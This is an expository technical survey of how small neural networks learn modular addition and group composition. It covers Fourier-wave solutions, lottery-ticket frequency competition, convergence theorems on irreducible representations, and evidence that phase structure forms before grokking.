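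The dual numbers illustrate what remains to be explained. Their multiplication rule is (a + bi)(c + di) = ac + (ad + bc)i. The first part of the answer is an ordinary product, but the second combines both parts of both inputs. A network that keeps this algebra apart from other components still has to compute ad + bc. If the transplant is made after the network has found the answer, its success shows that the network stores the answer in components, but the network may have computed it in another way.

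Transplants could also settle how the network modulo 165 works. One could copy the waves modulo 11 from a calculation in the class of 3 into a calculation in the class of 1. If the classes share their waves, only the answer's remainder modulo 11 should change. If each class has its own representation, the transplant should fail or produce an unpredictable answer.

### Non-commutative groups and network size

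Zheng and colleagues also included non-commutative groups, which fit the same framework when each group element is treated as a basis element of an algebra. By Wedderburn's theorem, which *On the structure of approximate rings* (2026) states in its general form, every finite-dimensional algebra with a zero radical is a product of matrix algebras. For S3, the group of permutations of three objects, the algebra over the residues modulo 5 is a product of two copies of the residues and one algebra of 2-by-2 matrices. These three components correspond to the group's three irreducible representations.

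On these groups the networks aligned with only some of the components. This fits the earlier finding that networks trained on S5 use only a few of its seven irreducible representations, since a transplant can't affect a component that the network doesn't use.

The test is also harder to interpret for groups. Modulo 15, every pair of remainders mod 3 and mod 5 corresponds to a residue, so every transplant has a well-defined answer. In S3, no permutation combines the sign of an even permutation with the matrix of a reflection, because every reflection is odd. After such a transplant, even a network that keeps the two representations separate would have no right answer, so low accuracy on a group could come partly from the choice of transplants.

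Zheng and colleagues also report that networks need more capacity to learn non-commutative operations, and that larger networks have enough. *Grokking Beyond Addition* likewise attributes its networks' failures on S3, D5, A4 and S4 to their width of 64, although scarce training data could also explain the failures. If a larger network learns the same group from the same training entries, scarce data can't be the only reason the smaller one failed.

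It is less clear what the small networks lack, since they probably have room for a finished solution. The circuit that Wu and colleagues found in networks trained on S5 needs one neuron for each pair of corners of a suitable shape. S3 can use a triangle (9 neurons), A4 and S4 a tetrahedron (16), and D5 a pentagon (25). A transformer would also need attention to keep the left and right inputs apart, but this should not require a vector much wider than 64.

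Any threshold at this width is therefore more likely to affect whether training finds the circuit than whether the network can hold it. Wider networks start with more neurons, so it is more likely that some begin close to useful ones. Retraining the networks from *Grokking Beyond Addition* at several widths, with the same tables and training entries, would show how much of their failure was due to width.

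## Theory and measurement of training: why these solutions appear

A trained network's weights can show that it adds by combining waves, but not why training produced that method. To explain this, researchers prove theorems about where training updates take weights that start out random. These proofs can also separate what depends on chance, such as a neuron's frequency, from what appears in every run. To make the proofs possible, researchers study simpler networks than those in most experiments.

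### Why a single frequency gives the widest margin

One approach looks for the best weights and leaves open how training reaches them. Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) took it in *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, for networks with one hidden layer. The margin is the right answer's lead over the other answers. Because a network can raise it just by scaling up its weights, only weights of the same total size can be compared fairly. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* that Morwani and colleagues used a non-standard measure of size and averaged the margin over the full table. (This is not the He whose team studied functions inferred from the prompt.)

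A short calculation shows why a wide margin favours waves. Take a neuron that squares its input, as in Gromov's network, with weights u(a) and v(b) for the inputs and w(c) for the answers. If the output weights average zero, its contribution to the total margin is

2 Σ u(a)·v(b)·w(a+b), summed over all a and b.

Writing each list of weights as a sum of waves turns this, up to a constant factor, into

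Σ UₖVₖWₖ · cos(φᵤ + φᵥ − φ_w), summed over the frequencies k,

where Uₖ, Vₖ and Wₖ are the strengths of the three waves and the φs are their phases.

Each term multiplies three strengths, so the total is larger when a neuron concentrates them on one frequency. If a neuron of fixed size splits every list equally among four frequencies, each wave is half as strong and each product is one eighth as large, so the four products add up to half of what a single frequency would give. The cosine is largest when the output phase equals the sum of the input phases, which is the condition in Gromov's construction.

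Training is not guaranteed to find the best weights, but He and colleagues show that it initially moves toward them. While the weights are small, the network gives all answers nearly equal probability, so lowering the usual loss is almost the same as raising the average margin.

### How frequencies compete

He and colleagues analyse squaring neurons trained on the full addition table, with tiny starting weights and updates so small that training becomes a continuous flow. Both inputs share the same weights. In each neuron, a frequency therefore has an input strength α, an output strength β and a misalignment D, the difference between twice the input phase and the output phase. Early in training, these change at the rates

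α′ = 2p·αβ·cos D

β′ = p·α²·cos D

D′ = −p·(4β + α²/β)·sin D

where p is the modulus. (The paper prints a minus sign inside the last bracket, but its separate equations for the two phases give a plus.)

Each of these equations involves only one frequency in one neuron, so each frequency develops independently. The misalignment shrinks towards zero unless it starts at exactly 180 degrees. The strengths grow when D is below 90 degrees and shrink when it is above.

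Stronger waves also grow faster, so a small lead soon becomes a large one. Suppose two frequencies are perfectly aligned, and α is √2 times β for both, a ratio that the equations preserve. If their output strengths start at 1.0 and 1.2, they grow to 2 and 3, and later to 5 and 30. The equations apply only while the weights are small, but if the weights start small enough, one frequency already dominates the neuron by the time the equations stop applying.

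He and colleagues call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine which frequency wins. They prove that if all frequencies start equally strong, the one with the smallest misalignment wins with high probability. A later paper by the same Yale team, *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, proves that for commutative groups, the strongest frequency wins if all phases start aligned. With ordinary random starting weights, frequencies differ in both strength and alignment, and in the team's simulations the winner typically started out comparatively strong and well aligned.

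A neuron's phases can align almost perfectly while its weights are still tiny. The equations keep α²β·sin D constant, so if α and β start equal, sin D falls to a thousandth of its initial value by the time β has grown eightfold.

The team's main experiments used ReLU, with 512 neurons and modulus 23, and the trained neurons again had one frequency each and matching phases. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value, x² or x⁴ after training left accuracy at 100%, but replacing it with x or x³ reduced accuracy to about 4%, about what guessing would give. As in the earlier ReLU networks, accuracy seems to depend on ReLU's even part, |x|/2, which is the same for x and −x. Training with squaring neurons was less reliable because a few fast-growing neurons dominated the output.

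### How the neurons combine

In the trained network, the neurons between them used all 11 frequencies, had similar strengths and had phases spread evenly around the circle. He and colleagues prove that if squaring neurons meet exact versions of these conditions, the logit for candidate c is proportional to

−1 + (p/2)·[c = a+b] + (p/4)·[c = 2a] + (p/4)·[c = 2b],

where a bracket is 1 if its equation holds modulo p and 0 otherwise. For 3 + 4 modulo 5, the right answer 2 scores 1.5. The answers 1 and 3 score 0.25, because they are 3 + 3 and 4 + 4, and the other two score −1.

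The extra peaks arise because the inputs share their weights, so squaring multiplies the wave for a by itself as well as by the wave for b. The correct answer still always has the largest output. Gromov's construction avoids the extra peaks by giving the two inputs independent phases.

The variety of phases matters as much as the variety of frequencies. In 128-neuron networks that He and colleagues constructed for arithmetic modulo 23, the loss was about 10⁻¹⁴ with all the frequencies, 0.03 with four and 1.64 with one. With all the frequencies but the phases confined to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, worse than the 3.14 of random guessing.

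### From frequencies to representations

*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* extends the analysis to every finite group, under these assumptions:

- **Network.** There is one hidden layer of M squaring neurons, with separate weights for the left and right inputs. The logit for c is (1/M) Σ s·ξ(c)·(θ¹(a) + θ²(b))², summed over the neurons, where s is a common scale.
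- **Data.** The network trains on the full table.
- **Start.** Each neuron's three lists of weights, θ¹, θ² and ξ, start as independent random points on a sphere and keep their length throughout. The scale s is small and fixed.
- **Loss.** The proof replaces the usual loss with an approximation that is accurate while the logits are close to zero.

For a group with n elements, the amount of a representation ρ in a list ν is given by the matrix

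ν̂[ρ] = (1/n) Σ ν(g)·ρ(g⁻¹), summed over all elements g.

The theorem says that, with probability 1 over the starting weights, every neuron converges to a state with two properties:

1. Only one non-trivial irreducible representation remains, together with its complex conjugate. The matrices for all others go to zero.
2. The three remaining matrices have rank one, and each is a positive multiple of a product of the other two: ξ̂ ∝ θ̂²θ̂¹, θ̂¹ ∝ (θ̂²)\*ξ̂ and θ̂² ∝ ξ̂(θ̂¹)\*, where \* stands for the conjugate transpose.

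For modular addition, the matrices are single complex numbers, and the second property means that the output phase is the sum of the input phases.

The proof treats training as a process that increases a matrix version of the margin sum above. Training could also stop at other points, for example with a neuron split between two representations. The paper shows that each of these points either attracts only a negligible set of starting weights or is a saddle point, where some direction still increases this quantity, so training from random weights ends at one of them with probability zero.

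The theorem offers a reason why each neuron in the S5 networks belongs to a single representation, which Stander and colleagues could not explain. If the matrix has rank one, the weight for g is the height of the point ρ(g)y along some direction x. In Wu and colleagues' circuit, y is a corner of a regular shape, so the height takes only a few values. The theorem allows y to be any vector, so it doesn't explain why the neurons follow cosets.

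If the vectors of many squaring neurons are spread evenly over all directions, the unwanted terms cancel and the logits are proportional to the character of a∘b∘c⁻¹, which can be checked by hand. Squaring neurons could therefore multiply matrices roughly as Chughtai and colleagues proposed, even though ReLU networks seem to tend toward the corners. The paper does not establish how the vectors are distributed for non-commutative groups.

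The theorem doesn't establish which representations a network learns either. In the Yale group's experiment on S4, neurons learned higher-dimensional representations more often, because random starting weights contain more of them. Chughtai and colleagues' S5 networks tended to learn lower-dimensional representations and never used the six-dimensional one. Those networks had ReLU neurons and were trained with weight decay on only part of the multiplication table, and any of these could account for the difference.

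A network of such neurons could still give wrong answers. The paper proves perfect accuracy only for commutative groups in which no wave, apart from the constant one, takes just the values +1 and −1. The proof covers addition modulo 113 but not multiplication, because the 112 non-zero residues have such a wave at frequency 56. For a non-commutative group of 21 elements, the evidence is an experiment in which the network reached 100% accuracy.

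### Deriving the waves from the data

He and colleagues begin their analysis of modular addition by writing the weights as waves. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* argues that this assumes the result it should explain, and starts from the training data instead. For each input a, it records how often each b occurs with each answer. For addition modulo 5 and a = 2, this gives a matrix that moves every b two places around the cycle 0, 1, 2, 3, 4. Shifting a wave changes only its phase, so the waves are eigenvectors of all these matrices. The main part of the early gradient splits into separate frequencies when written in terms of these waves.

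The objection is only partly fair, since any list of weights can be written as a sum of waves, whatever the network later learns. The analysis helps predict the features of other operations. For XOR, which compares two numbers digit by digit in binary, the shared eigenvectors are lists of +1s and −1s called the Hadamard basis. Networks trained on XOR with 64 elements developed these features. However, XOR is a commutative group, so the theorem about representations also predicts them.

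In this account, weight decay sets a threshold. A neuron survives if one of its frequencies grows quickly enough to overcome the decay, and otherwise shrinks towards zero. The team trained an MLP with 2,000 neurons on 80% of the addition table modulo 113, after replacing a tenth of the training answers with random ones:

| Weight decay | Correct training entries | Randomised training entries | Held-out entries |
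|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | learned | memorised | 0% |
| 0.0001 | learned | memorised | almost 100% |
| 0.0005 | learned | forgotten | generalised well |
| 0.001 | not learned | not learned | not learned |

The loss on the randomised entries initially fell faster than the loss on the correct ones. Early in training, entries that share both an input and an answer reinforce each other. Random answers sometimes repeat within a row or column of the addition table, whereas correct answers never do.

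To test the predictions for individual neurons, the team trained a network of 50 neurons on the full table modulo 7 and ran the simplified equations from the same starting weights. About half of the neurons ended up with a single frequency, and for 93% of those it was the predicted one, compared with about a third expected by chance, since there are only three frequencies modulo 7. The agreement is good, but it is based on about 25 neurons, and the paper doesn't claim that the approximation holds throughout training.

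### Structure in networks that have only memorised

If phases align while the weights are small, a network should contain matching waves before it can generalise. Swaroop (2026) looked for them in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*. The study trained MLPs with 256 ReLU neurons on 30% of the addition table modulo 97. In some runs, up to 30% of the training answers were wrong. Swaroop then rebuilt each network from a few numbers:

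1. Find the strongest frequency in each neuron's weights for the first input.
2. Read off the phases of the strongest waves in its two lists of input weights and its output weights.
3. Discard everything else, and replace the input weights with square waves and the output weights with cosine waves, all of equal strength.

The table gives the average accuracy on held-out entries over 15 seeds:

| Network | Original | Rebuilt |
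|---|---|---|
| No wrong answers, just after memorising | 0.00% | 85.2% |
| No wrong answers, end of training | 99.98% | 99.9% |
| 30% wrong answers, just after memorising | 0.10% | 67.6% |
| 30% wrong answers, end of training | 0.40% | 95.8% |

Applying the same procedure to random weights gave about 1% accuracy, the same as guessing, so the procedure alone doesn't produce the result. The result also depends on neurons in the trained networks whose output phase is the sum of their input phases.

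The original networks scored below chance on held-out entries just after memorising, probably because each answer occurs only once per row. Every answer a network has memorised for a given a is therefore wrong for the held-out entries in that row.

Swaroop concludes that grokking sharpens an algorithm that is already there. The evidence is good for the phases, but the rebuilding also removes the memorised material and makes all neurons equally strong, which the network itself has not yet done. When Swaroop kept the learned strengths and biases, accuracy just after memorising fell from 67–86% to 37–63%. The networks with 30% wrong answers never generalised, so having the right phases is not enough.

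The experiment also doesn't show that the memorising network uses these waves. In the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues, answers to the training questions began to depend on the key waves only after memorisation. The two findings come from different architectures but are compatible, because matching phases can form long before the network's answers depend on them.

A grokking run by He and colleagues, trained on 75% of the table modulo 23, is consistent with this account. By the end of memorisation, each neuron already had a leading frequency among weaker ones, but the network answered a held-out question correctly only when its mirror image was in the training set. Weight decay then removed the weaker frequencies while the leading ones kept growing, and the test loss dropped. In a final, slower stage, weight decay alone shrank the weights and accuracy rose towards 100%.

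The square waves are specific to ReLU and only approximate. A perfect square wave contains a wave at three times its frequency with 33% of the main wave's strength, and one at five times its frequency with 20%. In Swaroop's wider networks, these two waves reached 22% and 7%. The analysis by He and colleagues also predicts that ReLU adds weaker waves at such multiples.

Swaroop's results are harder to reconcile with the idea that the activation needs an even part. Tanh has no even part, and *Probability-Signature Dynamics* reports that networks with it generalised poorly, but Swaroop's tanh networks reached 99.6% accuracy. Their output phases equalled the sum of the input phases, either exactly or with an extra 180 degrees, and Swaroop does not explain why.

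Biases may be the reason. A bias shifts the input to tanh away from zero, and tanh curves downwards for positive inputs and upwards for negative ones. This curvature supplies the missing even part. The sign of that part depends on the sign of the bias, and changing it shifts the phase by 180 degrees. Comparing each neuron's bias with its phase would test this.

### Partial tables, transformers and the failed polynomials

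The Yale group's convergence theorems assume training on the full table, which leaves no unseen entries, so they can't predict a delay between memorising and generalising. The group lists training on part of a table as an open problem. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* goes somewhat further by treating missing and wrong entries as random disturbances of the full table's gradient, which average out to zero and shrink as the training share grows. This helps explain why more data makes learning easier, but it applies only while the weights are small. Gu and colleagues' theorem covers partial tables, but doesn't describe how the weights change during training.

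None of the theorems described here includes attention. They predict that the neurons together use every frequency, as they do in MLPs without a learned embedding, but the transformer studied by Nanda and colleagues relied on five frequencies. In the theory, every neuron has its own input weights, so frequencies compete only within a neuron. In a transformer, all neurons read from one embedding, and a frequency that grows there helps every neuron that uses it. Frequencies may then compete across the whole network until only a few remain.

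The method in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* can also be tried on the polynomial x³ + xy² + y, although the paper doesn't do so. Each x gives a matrix that sends y to x³ + xy² + y modulo 97. Applying the matrix for x = 2 and then the one for x = 1 takes 0 to 73, while the opposite order takes 0 to 11. Since these matrices don't commute, they can't share a full set of eigenvectors, so no set of waves makes the frequencies independent.

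This test is too strict, because it also rules out x² + y², which transformers learn from 30% of the table. A looser test allows one set of waves for y and another for the answers. The polynomial x² + y² passes this test, with waves in y² for the first set and ordinary waves for the second. But x³ + xy² + y still fails if the number of waves is limited to the number of residues. When x = 0 the answer is y, which links the two sets, so the matrices must again commute.

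Composition in S5 fails both tests for the same reason, yet transformers learn it, using matrices instead of waves. Failing the tests therefore shows only that the argument for waves doesn't apply to the polynomial. None of these results explains why transformers didn't learn the polynomial even when trained on up to 95% of its table.
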